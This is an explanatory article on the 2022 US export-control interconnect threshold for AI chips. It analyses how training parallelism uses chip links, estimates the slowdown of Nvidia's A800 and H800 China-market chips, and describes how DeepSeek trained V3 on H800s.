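# Low-communication AI training and interconnect thresholds for chips

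## The 2022 rule and the links it measured

An interconnect threshold is a legal limit based on how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips. The United States adopted one on October 7, 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued a rule requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at passing data to other chips. The second test makes sense if thousands of chips have to work on one large AI model and exchange results constantly, because a chip with slow links is then poorly suited to the work, however fast it calculates.

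Several developments have since challenged that idea. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers versions of its products with slower links, and a year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) removed "interconnect bandwidth" from the criteria it checked. Meanwhile, researchers developed low-communication training, a family of methods that let separate groups of chips train one model while exchanging far less data than usual. Whether link speed can still distinguish chips a government wants to control from other chips depends on which links training uses and how heavily.

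### Chips, clusters and a training step

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known examples. Manufacturers typically put four or eight accelerators in one server, and operators join many servers through a network to form a cluster.

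A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts over many thousands of steps. Each step begins with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers to predict each next word. They compare these predictions with the real text to measure the error. Then they work backwards through the layers to calculate, for each parameter, how much the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. The gradient is the full list of these sensitivities, one for each parameter. Finally, the chips update the model by moving each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

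Training a large model on one chip would take too long, and the model would not fit in the chip's memory. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes before any gradients are calculated. The largest version of Nvidia's A100, the accelerator central to the 2022 rule, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers therefore split the work across chips, and they can do so in three ways.

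In data parallelism, different groups of chips train on different text. Each group holds a full copy of the model, called a replica. At the end of every step, the replicas average their gradients so that they all make the same update and remain identical.

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within each layer across chips, with each chip holding a slice of the layer's parameters. The chips must combine their partial results before starting the next layer, so they communicate many times within a single training step.

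In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers. Each chip sends its output to the next one during the forward pass, and the error signals travel back along the same route.

Large runs usually combine all three. The three differ greatly in how much data they send and in how long the receiving chips can wait for it, so it matters which kind of link carries which exchange.

### Three kinds of link

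Chip makers usually quote link speeds in gigabytes per second (GB/s), and network engineers in gigabits per second (Gbit/s). A byte is eight bits, so a 200 Gbit/s network carries 25 GB/s.

The fastest connection is the chip-to-chip link, which joins accelerators inside one server or, in newer designs, one rack of servers. Nvidia's version is NVLink. The A100 has twelve NVLink connections, each able to carry 25 GB/s in each direction at the same time, for a total of 300 GB/s each way (Nvidia, 2020).

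The server network connects the servers within one data centre, using cables and switches that follow a standard such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. Nvidia's example for the A100 was InfiniBand at 200 Gbit/s. A port of that speed carries data at the same rate as one of the chip's twelve NVLink connections.

Outside the building, the only links are long-distance ones, and their speeds vary widely. A company that pays enough can lease or lay dedicated fibre between two data centres and get very high speeds, while an ordinary internet connection might run at 1 Gbit/s. Distance also adds a delay that spending more can't remove. Light in glass fibre covers roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a message and its reply need at least ten milliseconds between sites 1,000 kilometres apart.

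The table shows how long 100 gigabytes would take over each kind of link at full speed, in one direction.

| Link | Example | Speed in one direction | Time for 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-to-chip link | All twelve NVLink connections of an A100 | 300 GB/s | 0.3 seconds |
| Server network | 200 Gbit/s InfiniBand | 25 GB/s | 4 seconds |
| Long-distance link | 1 Gbit/s internet connection | 0.125 GB/s | About 13 minutes |

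Hardware makers have raised the first two figures since 2020. The ordering has stayed the same.

An accelerator also has a very fast connection to its own memory, the chips beside it that hold the parameters and intermediate results. On the first A100, this connection ran at 1,555 GB/s. Because it links the accelerator to its own storage rather than to another accelerator, it is not interconnect, and the 2022 rule specifically excluded it.

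### What entry 3A090 counted

The 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, added entry 3A090 to the Commerce Control List, which names the goods whose export the United States restricts. From October 21, 2022, exporters needed a licence to send China any chip that met the entry's description, and the Bureau reviewed applications under a presumption of denial. A companion entry, 4A090, covered computers containing such chips, and another provision extended the controls to chips that foreign factories make with certain American technology.

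To meet the description, a chip must have an aggregate bidirectional transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more, over all its inputs and outputs, to or from integrated circuits other than volatile memories. It must also have a processing performance of 4,800 or more, in a unit explained below.

"Aggregate" means the combined speed of all the links. An A100 has twelve NVLink connections of 50 GB/s each, which add up to 600 GB/s.

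"Bidirectional" means that traffic out and traffic in both count. Twelve connections at 25 GB/s each way carry 300 GB/s in one direction and 600 GB/s in both, which is exactly the threshold. Someone used to one-way figures would describe the same chip as a 300 GB/s part. The two measures are easy to confuse, and Nvidia has used both for PCIe, the general-purpose connector between the chip and the rest of the server. Its post introducing the A100 gives the one-way figure, 31.5 GB/s, while the A100 datasheet gives the two-way figure, 64 GB/s.

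Read literally, "all inputs and outputs" includes PCIe as well as NVLink, so an A100 reaches about 664 GB/s. Switching off one of its twelve NVLink connections, which carry 50 GB/s each, would therefore not bring it under the threshold, because about 614 GB/s would remain. Switching off two would leave about 564 GB/s.

The 600 GB/s test measured interconnect because it excluded traffic to volatile memory. Volatile memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and it includes the fast memory beside an accelerator. Without the exclusion, the first A100 would have reached about two and a half times the threshold on memory traffic alone, and a chip with fast memory but no link to any other accelerator would also have met it.

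The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the stated rate, so a manufacturer could not avoid it by slowing the links in software that a customer could later change. Officials did not have to measure the rate, because the rule used the highest figure the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. The A100's datasheet listed NVLink at 600 GB/s.

The clause describes a single chip and doesn't cover how many other chips that chip can reach. Nvidia sold the A100 both in a version for eight-chip servers, where switches connect all the accelerators, and as a plug-in card with an NVLink bridge that joins only two. The datasheet lists 600 GB/s for both. The clause also has no figure for the server network or for connections between sites.

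The processing-performance part of the entry multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. American rules later named this measure total processing performance, or TPP. This puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, since chips can do more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. In the rule's example, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both give 4,800. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits, which gives 4,992 either way, four percent above the 4,800 threshold. Nvidia also advertises double those speeds for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but the rule doesn't count the doubling.

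A chip needed a licence under 3A090 only if it met both the computing-speed and the transfer-rate conditions. A chip with ten times the A100's computing speed and links totalling 599 GB/s would therefore have been outside the entry. The A100 was so close to both thresholds that a modest cut to either figure would have taken it outside too. A lower-tier entry in the same rule, 3A991.p, covered any chip that performed 8 trillion operations per second or had a transfer rate of 150 GB/s. But that entry carried only anti-terrorism controls, which bear on destinations such as Iran, Syria and North Korea, and did not by itself require a licence for China.

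Six weeks before the October 2022 rule appeared, the government wrote to Nvidia about its exports to China. Shacknews, in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022), reprinted the company's filing to investors, in which Nvidia reported that it now needed a licence to send China the A100, its forthcoming successor, the H100, and any future chip whose peak performance and chip-to-chip speed both equalled or exceeded thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100". The October rule turned that description into figures, so the 600 GB/s threshold was the specification of a product already on sale. The rule contains no calculation deriving it from the traffic a training run generates or the speed below which training becomes impractical.

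### Supercomputers and the slower links

A second part of the rule came closer to covering the network between servers. It required a licence for certain listed items if the exporter knew they were going into a supercomputer in China. The Bureau defined a supercomputer as a system with a computing capacity of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion calculations per second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. An A100 reaches at most 19.5 trillion calculations per second at 64-bit precision, so a little over 5,100 of them would meet the 64-bit threshold.

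A note to the definition described a typical supercomputer as having thousands of "closely coupled" computing cores. A commenter asked whether the type of interconnect mattered, and the Bureau of Industry and Security answered in its 2023 revision of the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. It explained that the phrase referred to cores working in parallel in the same location over a high-speed interconnect such as InfiniBand or Ethernet, and that computers communicating over the internet across long distances did not meet the definition. It also explained that the note added no requirement to the main definition, which specifies no link speed.

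The 2022 rule treated the three kinds of link differently. It set a numerical threshold for the chip-to-chip link, mentioned the server network in describing what supercomputers are normally like, and left machines connected only over the internet outside that category. The last choice was ordinary for 2022, when few people would have considered scattered computers a serious way to train a large model.

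### What officials said the control was for

The rule's purpose was military, and it addressed AI because AI could serve military ends. The Bureau wrote in 2022 that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and planning, improve autonomous weapons systems and electronic warfare, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its citizens. It wanted to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips or further develop AI and supercomputing for these uses. The Bureau was more explicit about training in its 2023 revision, explaining that AI models trained on advanced chips can help in designing and using weapons and surveillance systems.

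Thea Kendler, then the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export administration, explained the thinking behind the rule to exporters in *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule* (2022). She said the government had given up its old aim of staying a step or two ahead in basic technologies such as advanced chips, and now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". The Bureau had nonetheless drawn the controls narrowly, she said, to cover only the items of greatest concern and avoid disrupting ordinary trade. Asked which definition of AI the officials had used, she said that they had used none and that the controls depended on the chip's technical parameters.

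There is little explanation of why the rule included a transfer-rate threshold. Kendler said the restrictions covered chips that exceed a very high performance threshold and are "also capable of very rapidly sending information to other chips", which describes the test but doesn't justify it. The rule's statement of purpose covers the uses of advanced computing in some detail but gives no separate reason why a chip's connection to other chips should decide whether it needs a licence.

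The reasoning was probably that large models need many chips at once, so the speed at which chips exchange results limits how much of their combined arithmetic a developer can use. If so, a narrow rule aimed at this kind of computing would cover chips designed to work in large groups and exclude, for example, a video game graphics card, which may calculate very quickly but has no fast link to other cards. Nvidia made a similar point in a 2020 brochure for its A100 servers, writing that spreading applications over many GPUs "requires extremely fast movement of data". Nvidia was selling the fast links, so this is weak evidence of how much speed a developer strictly needs.

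The premise of the 2022 rule is that a chip with slower links is much less useful for large-scale training. This depends on two claims, and the first could be true without the second. The first is that, with the usual methods, slowing the links between chips slows training a lot. The second is that dividing the work differently, buying more chips, and finding methods that exchange less data would all fail to make up for slow links or would cost too much. Even the first claim is not obvious, because clusters of A100s with all their NVLink connections intact already sent data between servers over a network about a twelfth as fast.

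## What data a training run moves, and over which links

How much a slow link slows training depends on how many bytes the chips must send, how often they send them, and whether they have to stop work until the bytes arrive. With the usual methods, anyone who knows the model's shape and the batch size can calculate the number of bytes in advance. The formulas mainly use four quantities. P is the number of parameters, b is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the chips process together, d is the hidden size, or how many numbers represent each token as it passes from layer to layer, and s is the number of bytes per number, usually two.

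### Gradients between replicas

In data parallelism, the replicas average their gradients once per step. A gradient has one number for every parameter, so it takes up P × s bytes, where P is the number of parameters and s is the size of each number in bytes.

The exchange is an all-reduce, which adds up lists of numbers from several participants and gives everyone the total. If each of N replicas sent its whole gradient to all the others, it would send N − 1 copies. The usual ring method sends much less data when N is large, as Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial on training traffic. The replicas form a ring and cut the gradient into N pieces. Each passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on, until every replica has one finished piece. The finished pieces then go round the ring again. Over both rounds, each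 replica sends 2 × (N − 1)/N × P × s bytes, which is the size of one gradient with two replicas and nearly two gradients with many.

Suppose two replicas train a 70-billion-parameter model, and each sends the other two bytes per parameter during every ten-second step. Each replica then sends 140 GB per step, an average of 14 GB/s, or 112 Gbit/s, each way.

The 2022 threshold of 600 GB/s, or 2,400 Gbit/s each way, is about 21 times the 112 Gbit/s the replica needs. The gap per chip is wider, because the threshold applied to a single chip and that rate is for the whole replica. Training takes four to ten times as much memory as the model alone, according to Avesani and colleagues, so this model would need 560 to 1,400 GB, or 7 to 18 of the largest A100s. If the replica has 16 chips that share the exchange equally, each sends 7 Gbit/s.

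With many replicas the ring sends nearly 280 GB per step, which roughly doubles these rates. The even spread also assumes that the chips keep calculating while they send. They mostly can, because the backward pass finishes the last layers first, and the chips can send those gradients while they work on the earlier layers. But even if they stopped calculating to send, 16 A100s with a 200 Gbit/s network port each could send 140 GB in 0.35 seconds, or 3.5 percent of the step. Over a 1 Gbit/s internet connection the same exchange would take about 19 minutes, which is why methods for training over such connections let each replica take many steps between exchanges.

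### Activations inside a replica

Tensor parallelism produces far more traffic, because the chips must run an all-reduce each time they add up their partial results within a layer. The totals, called activations, take up b × d × s bytes for b tokens. In the standard design, the chips run this all-reduce twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

Avesani and colleagues worked through an example in which eight GPUs train a GPT-2-style model with each layer split across them. The model has 128 million parameters, 12 layers and a hidden size of 768. The GPUs process 32,768 tokens at a time, so each all-reduce covers about 50 MB, and in the forward pass they start a new one every 1.5 milliseconds. A full batch of 524,288 tokens takes 768 all-reduces, which cover 39 GB. With data parallelism, the same GPUs would need one all-reduce of 256 MB per batch. Splitting the layers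 therefore moves about 150 times as much data. Developers accept the extra traffic for large models because one chip can't hold the whole model.

The same arithmetic applies to the 70-billion-parameter model. Models of that size typically have about 80 layers and a hidden size of about 8,192. Suppose the replica's 16 A100s form two pipeline stages of eight chips, and each stage splits its 40 layers across its chips by tensor parallelism. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the 16 chips process about 48,000 tokens in ten seconds at 40 percent of their rated speed. In that time, each chip sends about 220 GB of activations to the others in its stage. Its share of the gradient exchange is less than 9 GB.

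Tensor-parallel exchanges are hard to overlap with computation, as Feng, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *RailX*, a network design for very large clusters, so the time spent sending data mostly adds to the length of the step. At 300 GB/s each way, sending 220 GB takes 0.7 seconds on top of the ten seconds of calculation. At half that speed it takes 1.5 seconds, which makes the step about 7 percent longer. Over a server network at 25 GB/s it would take nearly nine seconds and almost double the step.

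On these figures, a modest cut in chip-to-chip link speed would slow training only modestly, but a fixed limit on that speed becomes more restrictive as chips get faster. A chip with ten times the A100's computing speed would finish the ten seconds of calculation in one second and still spend 0.7 seconds sending activations.

Pipeline parallelism moves the same kind of data much less often. The chips send activations only between one stage and the next, b × d × s bytes forwards and the same amount back. In the 70-billion-parameter example that is 0.8 GB each way per step, far less than the 140 GB of gradients. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) gives a typical size of more than 32 MB for a single transfer in a large model.

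A pipeline stage has nothing to do until the previous stage sends its output, so developers split the batch into m smaller pieces, called micro-batches, and feed them through one after another. With p stages and a simple schedule, the chips still stand idle for a fraction (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time. With four stages and eight micro-batches, that is 3/11, or 27 percent. Better schedules fill most of these gaps by postponing work that no other stage is waiting for. Using more micro-batches doesn't change the total number of bytes sent, but it splits them into more transfers, and any late transfer can hold up the next stage.

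### Routing tokens to experts

Many recent large models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Developers put the experts on different chips, which is called expert parallelism. A chip must then send each token's activations to the chips holding the chosen experts and collect the results. With k experts per token, sending the activations takes b × k × d × s bytes and returning the results takes the same, and the backward pass repeats both transfers. Engineers call this pattern an all-to-all because any chip may need to send data to any other.

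*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by the Chinese developer DeepSeek on the hardware behind its V3 model, gives an example of how long it takes to move data between chips. A chip handles 32 tokens, each going to nine experts, with a hidden size of about 7,000. Each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back, for a total of about 6 MB per layer. Moving this data takes 121 microseconds over a 400 Gbit/s network port and 7 microseconds over NVLink at 900 GB/s. The example is for answering users' questions, which requires only the forward pass, but the formula for each exchange is the same in training.

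DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 largely without fast chip-to-chip links. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it used 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia made with slower NVLink for the Chinese market. It divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages and used no tensor parallelism. It spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so the all-to-all traffic had to cross the network between servers. To limit that traffic, DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four servers, sent one copy to each of those servers, and passed further copies along over NVLink. It also scheduled calculations to run during the exchanges, and reported that this could keep both the all-to-all and the pipeline traffic from adding to the training time.

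Expert parallelism also scales to many chips better than tensor parallelism. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) explains that once the chips far outnumber the experts each token uses, adding more chips no longer increases the traffic. Each token is still sent to only a few experts, however many there are in total. With ordinary tensor parallelism, every chip added to the group has to take part in every all-reduce.

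Experts do make gradients bigger, though, because P counts every expert, including those a given token doesn't use. A model that uses 70 billion parameters per token but has 700 billion in total would send 1.4 terabytes of gradients per step between two replicas, ten times as much as a model with 70 billion in total.

### Which link carries which traffic

The table puts the formulas side by side. For the two all-reduces, each participant sends up to twice the size shown.

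| Way of splitting the work | What the chips send | How often | Size of one exchange | Usual link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients | Once per step | P × s | Server network, sometimes long-distance |
| Tensor parallelism | Activations within a layer | Four times per layer for each micro-batch | b × d × s | Chip-to-chip |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations between stages | Once each way per boundary for each micro-batch | b × d × s | Server network |
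| Expert parallelism | Activations to and from k experts | Four times per expert layer for each micro-batch | b × k × d × s | Chip-to-chip and server network |

Measurements from real training runs agree with the formulas. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, trained models of 1.5 to 145 billion parameters and compared the traffic with predictions from similar formulas. In the larger models, tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99 percent of the bytes. Its traffic took 10 to 45 percent of each step's time, while gradient and pipeline traffic together took about 1 percent.

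Those percentages are higher than the 7 percent in the A100 example, which assumed links running at their full advertised speed. Some of the machines that Li and colleagues used had no NVLink and sent everything over PCIe. The researchers also recalculated activations in the backward pass to save memory, which required six all-reduces per layer instead of four. Most of their runs had only two replicas because they had few GPUs, but adding replicas would at most double the gradient traffic, so its 1 percent share would remain small. Links do limit training in practice, and by a lot in some jobs: in records the researchers obtained of five commercial training jobs on 384 to 1,664 GPUs, the maximum share of time spent on communication of all kinds ranged from 20 to 55 percent, depending on the model.

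Since Llama 4, Meta has trained models on more than 100,000 GPUs spread across several buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the traffic is divided. Tensor and expert parallelism stay within one zone of a building, and pipeline traffic runs between zones. Only data-parallel traffic travels between buildings, because the chips can mostly exchange it while they keep calculating. In Meta's version of data parallelism, this traffic includes parameters as well as gradients. It makes up just 11.3 percent of total traffic.

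The 600 GB/s threshold therefore affects the heavy traffic inside a replica, especially from tensor parallelism. It has very little effect on traffic between replicas, which needs a small fraction of that speed and usually runs over links for which the rule gave no speed threshold. A country whose chips all fell below the threshold could still connect as many replicas as before, but each replica would run somewhat slower, or its developers would have to divide the model differently, as DeepSeek did.

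### Delay is a separate problem

Bandwidth is how many bytes a link carries per second. Latency is how long a message takes to start arriving. A transfer takes roughly the latency plus the message size divided by the bandwidth, so the time depends mostly on bandwidth for large messages and on latency for small ones. On the NVSwitch machines that Li and colleagues tested, a message had to reach 128 MB before it used the link's full speed.

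Latency adds up when exchanges must happen one after another. A ring all-reduce among 64 chips takes 126 rounds, each with its own start-up delay. Software can instead arrange the chips as a tree, passing totals up to one chip and back down. This takes only about 12 rounds but uses bandwidth less efficiently, so it suits small messages.

How the work is split matters much more over long distances. Two replicas 1,000 kilometres apart exchange gradients once per step, which adds only a few milliseconds of delay to a ten-second step. If the two sites instead split every layer of the 70-billion-parameter model between them, each micro-batch would need 320 sequential exchanges, four for each of 80 layers. At five milliseconds each, the delay would add at least 1.6 seconds per micro-batch, and more bandwidth would not reduce it.

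### A model of the limits

In *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), Ege Erdil of Epoch AI and David Schneider-Joseph tried to find out how large a training run could get before moving data became the main obstacle. They simplified a language model to its matrix multiplications, which are most of the work, and derived the traffic for all four kinds of parallelism. Their simulator then tried the possible combinations of these on a cluster and chose the fastest, assuming a three-month run on chips that never fail.

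A larger run in the same three months needs more chips, so each chip gets a smaller piece of every multiplication. Small pieces are inefficient because they need more data movement per operation. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations but reads and writes only about 3n² numbers, so halving n cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the data movement by only a factor of four. Processing more text per step would keep the pieces large, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, extra text barely improves the gradient and most of the added computation is wasted.

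Erdil and Schneider-Joseph counted a run as efficient if its chips achieved at least 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain. Clusters of A100s fell below that threshold at about 3 × 10²⁸ total operations, and clusters of H100s at about 2 × 10²⁸. The H100's limit was lower because its arithmetic had improved more than its links and memory. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a plain-language account of the work, put the largest known run at the time at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, about 1/400 of the H100 limit.

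The network between servers was the main bandwidth limit in their calculations. When they gave the simulated H100s NVLink speed to every other chip in the cluster, the limit on training compute rose about twentyfold, to 4 × 10²⁹ operations. This is evidence that interconnect matters a great deal at extreme scale, but the 2022 rule set no threshold for the network between servers.

Latency sets a harder limit, because buying more chips doesn't help. Epoch AI derives the limit from a common rule of thumb that a model with P parameters should train on 20P tokens, which takes 20P/B steps with B tokens per step. Each step passes through L layers forwards and backwards, with two multiplications per layer each way, so it takes at least 4 × L × t, where t is the shortest possible delay for one multiplication and its exchange. The whole run therefore lasts at least 80 × P × L × t/B. If a run lasts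 three months, with 120 layers, a delay of 9 microseconds and 4 million tokens per step, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10³¹ operations to train.

These results depend heavily on how fast the batch can grow. The limits rise with the square of the batch size, and in 2024 there was little published research on how large a batch big models could use. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that the efficient limit would rise from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ under the fastest growth anyone had reported, which they thought optimistic. Epoch AI tried another estimate, published just before their paper, and got 3 × 10³⁰. The limits are weak forecasts because this one assumption can change them by a factor of 100 or 100,000, but the account of which links fill up first is more dependable.

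Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* later considered a run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which is beyond the original limit, over 23 sites in the eastern United States connected by a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre. Newer research suggested that a run of this size could use 1.1 billion tokens per step, compared with 4 million in the 2024 calculation, so each step would last about five seconds. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and the sites would synchronise at every step. Light would take 24 milliseconds to travel the distance, and sending the gradients at 6 million Gbit/s would take about 190 milliseconds. Together that is less than 5 percent of the step, even if computation paused during communication.

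Epoch AI estimated that the network between the data centres would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building them. The estimate covers only traffic between sites and assumes that coordination within each site is solved, so it doesn't overturn the earlier finding about links within a cluster. It also depends on dedicated fibre. Epoch AI calculated that over a 10 Gbit/s business internet connection, sites could exchange gradients within one second only for models of up to about 560 million parameters.

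## The A800 and H800: chips built just under the threshold

### What Nvidia changed

The 2022 rule covered only chips that met both of its conditions, so a chip maker could stay outside it by falling short on one. Nvidia reduced link speed in the A800, which has the same computing speed as the A100 but runs NVLink at 400 GB/s instead of 600 GB/s. Chinese server makers were offering the A800 within weeks of the rule. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the chip had gone into production in the third quarter of 2022 and "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test. This wording matches the rule's clause on chips that are "programmable to have" the restricted rate. The production date suggests that Nvidia had started work after the government's August letter, which told it roughly where the limits would fall.

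In March 2023 Nvidia announced the H800, the Chinese version of the faster H100. This time it cut the link speed by more than half. The H100 for eight-chip servers has 900 GB/s of NVLink, and DeepSeek gives 400 GB/s for the H800 in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*. In an early report, Tom's Hardware relayed an estimate from a source in the Chinese chip industry that the H800 had about half the H100's link speed. It took this to mean 300 GB/s, which is half the 600 GB/s of the H100 plug-in card, not of the server version. Lenovo, which sold the H800 as a plug-in card, lists 400 GB/s for that version too.

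| Chip (server version) | NVLink, both directions added | NVLink, each direction | Speed at 16 bits, trillion operations per second | Processing performance in the rule's unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | 300 GB/s | 312 | 4,992 |
| A800 | 400 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 312 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 900 GB/s | 450 GB/s | 989 | About 15,800 |
| H800 | 400 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 989 | About 15,800 |

Under 3A090, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both 600 GB/s in transfer rate and 4,800 in computing performance. Both chips met the computing condition, the H800 more than three times over. But even counting the PCIe connector, which the rule's wording seems to include, the A800 reaches only about 464 GB/s and the H800 about 528 GB/s, so neither needed a licence.

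Nvidia also cut the H800's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which is used in scientific simulations but not needed for AI training. Lenovo lists 0.8 trillion 64-bit operations per second for the H800 card, while the Nvidia datasheet that Cisco hosts lists up to 51 trillion for the equivalent H100 card. The two cards have the same 16-bit speed. DeepSeek attributes both the NVLink cut and the 64-bit cut to regulatory compliance, although the chip entry had no separate limit for 64-bit speed. Nvidia was probably thinking of the rule's definition of a supercomputer. About 1,500 H100s would reach its 64-bit threshold of 100 petaflops. The H800 is so slow at 64-bit arithmetic that a cluster of them would in practice meet the definition only through its 32-bit threshold, which takes about 3,000 chips.

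### How many Chinese companies bought

Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 in large numbers for as long as they were legal. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 29,000 A800s and 7,400 H800s in the first quarter of 2023, give or take roughly 25 percent. It also estimates that the two chips made up about a fifth of Nvidia's AI chip revenue through late 2023, based on China's 19 percent share of the company's data-centre sales.

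In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery by the end of the year. The companies' orders totaled $5 billion, according to the Inquirer's account of that report, *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips to power AI* (2023). By October, Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China, according to *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

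Many buyers were better off than before the rule because the H800 was much faster at arithmetic than the chips they already had. Tencent estimated in April 2023 that H800 systems would cut the time to train its largest AI model from 11 days to four, The Financial Express reported. This was a company's forecast about its own new product, but a speedup is plausible because an H800 calculates about three times as fast as an A100 while keeping two thirds of its link speed.

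### What the slower link costs

Nvidia's customers elsewhere could buy the H100, so the rule's effect on Chinese buyers is the difference between an H800 and an H100. Tensor parallelism gives the clearest estimate because it sends the most data over NVLink. Suppose eight chips in one server train a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192, splitting every layer among them. Each chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second while calculating, about 40 percent of the H100's rated 16-bit speed.

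At six operations per parameter, each token takes 420 billion operations. The eight chips together perform 3,200 trillion operations per second, enough for about 7,600 tokens per second. Each token needs 320 all-reduces of 8,192 two-byte numbers. With the ring method among eight chips, each chip sends 1.75 times the size of each all-reduce, or 9.2 MB per token. Each chip therefore sends about 70 GB for every second it spends calculating.

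An H100 can send 450 GB/s each way, so those 70 GB take 0.16 seconds. An H800 sends 200 GB/s and takes 0.35 seconds. If the chips can't calculate while they wait, one second's worth of calculation takes 1.16 seconds on H100s and 1.35 seconds on H800s, so training takes about 17 percent longer.

The estimate changes slightly with the assumptions. DeepSeek reported reaching about 160 GB/s of the H800's rated 200 GB/s, and if the H100 also reaches 80 percent of its rated link speed, the slowdown rises to 20 percent. Recalculating activations in the backward pass to save memory adds both data transfer and arithmetic, and the slowdown at full link speed is then about 19 percent. With efficient software that sustains 600 trillion operations per second, the slowdown is 24 percent. The A800 is only about 3 percent slower than the A100 on a job where the A100 runs at 40 percent of its rated computing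 speed and sends about 22 GB for each second of calculation.

On other workloads too, the H800's slowdown is 1.25 times the share of time an H100 spends waiting for NVLink, because the H800's link is 2.25 times slower. In the example, the H100s wait about 13 percent of the time, which gives the slowdown of about 17 percent.

Published figures are mostly close to these. Industry experts told Reuters in 2023 that, compared with Nvidia's fastest American chips, the H800 would probably take 10 to 30 percent longer on some AI tasks and could double some costs (The Japan Times, 2023). That slowdown would mean that H100s spend 8 to 24 percent of their time waiting for NVLink, which is plausible for large models. Doubling the time would require them to wait 80 percent of the time, which would be strange for a well-organised training run. The experts may have had other costs in mind, or jobs that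 depend unusually heavily on the link.

Patel and colleagues described both chips as performing nearly identically to the originals in real AI applications. That fits the A800 better than the H800. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA A800 China-Tailored GPU Performance within 70% of A100* repeated a claim from the Chinese site MyDrivers that the A800 achieves about 70 percent of the A100's performance. This is very unlikely for training. The A800's link is 1.5 times slower, so a job would run at 70 percent of the A100's speed only if the A100s spent about six sevenths of their time waiting for NVLink. The 70 percent figure is close to the ratio of the two link speeds, 400 to 600, and may come from it.

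All of these estimates are for the links inside a server. The rule did not restrict the network between servers, so a Chinese company could give its H800s the same 400 Gbit/s InfiniBand ports that American companies used with H100s. It could also divide a model so that less of the traffic used NVLink, as DeepSeek did in the best-documented example.

### How DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, published five months later, describe how the company adapted the training to its 2,048 H800s.

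Its most direct response to the limited NVLink bandwidth was to avoid tensor parallelism, which it called inefficient under that limit. The model's large layers still fit into memory because most of their parameters belonged to 256 separate experts, and it placed four whole experts on each of 64 chips. It also saved chip memory in smaller ways, such as keeping a running average of the parameters, used to check the model's progress, in the servers' ordinary memory.

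Without further measures, the chips would have spent about half the training time waiting for the all-to-all traffic among the experts. DeepSeek solved this with a schedule called DualPipe, which divides the work on each micro-batch into four parts: attention (the part of a layer that relates each token to earlier ones), sending activations out to the experts, the experts' calculations, and collecting the results. It then pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another, so that a chip calculates for one while it sends data for the other. To keep pairs available, DeepSeek feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends at once. Each chip therefore has to hold parameters for two positions in the pipeline, which doubles the memory they take up. The extra memory was manageable because each chip held only a small part of the model.

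DeepSeek also reduced the number of bytes it sent. It sent activations to the experts as one-byte numbers instead of two-byte ones, which halved the outgoing traffic, but kept two bytes for the returning results because accuracy suffered otherwise. It developed a more accurate one-byte format for the return trip, then dropped it because converting numbers to and from the format could add 50 to 100 percent to the time the exchange took.

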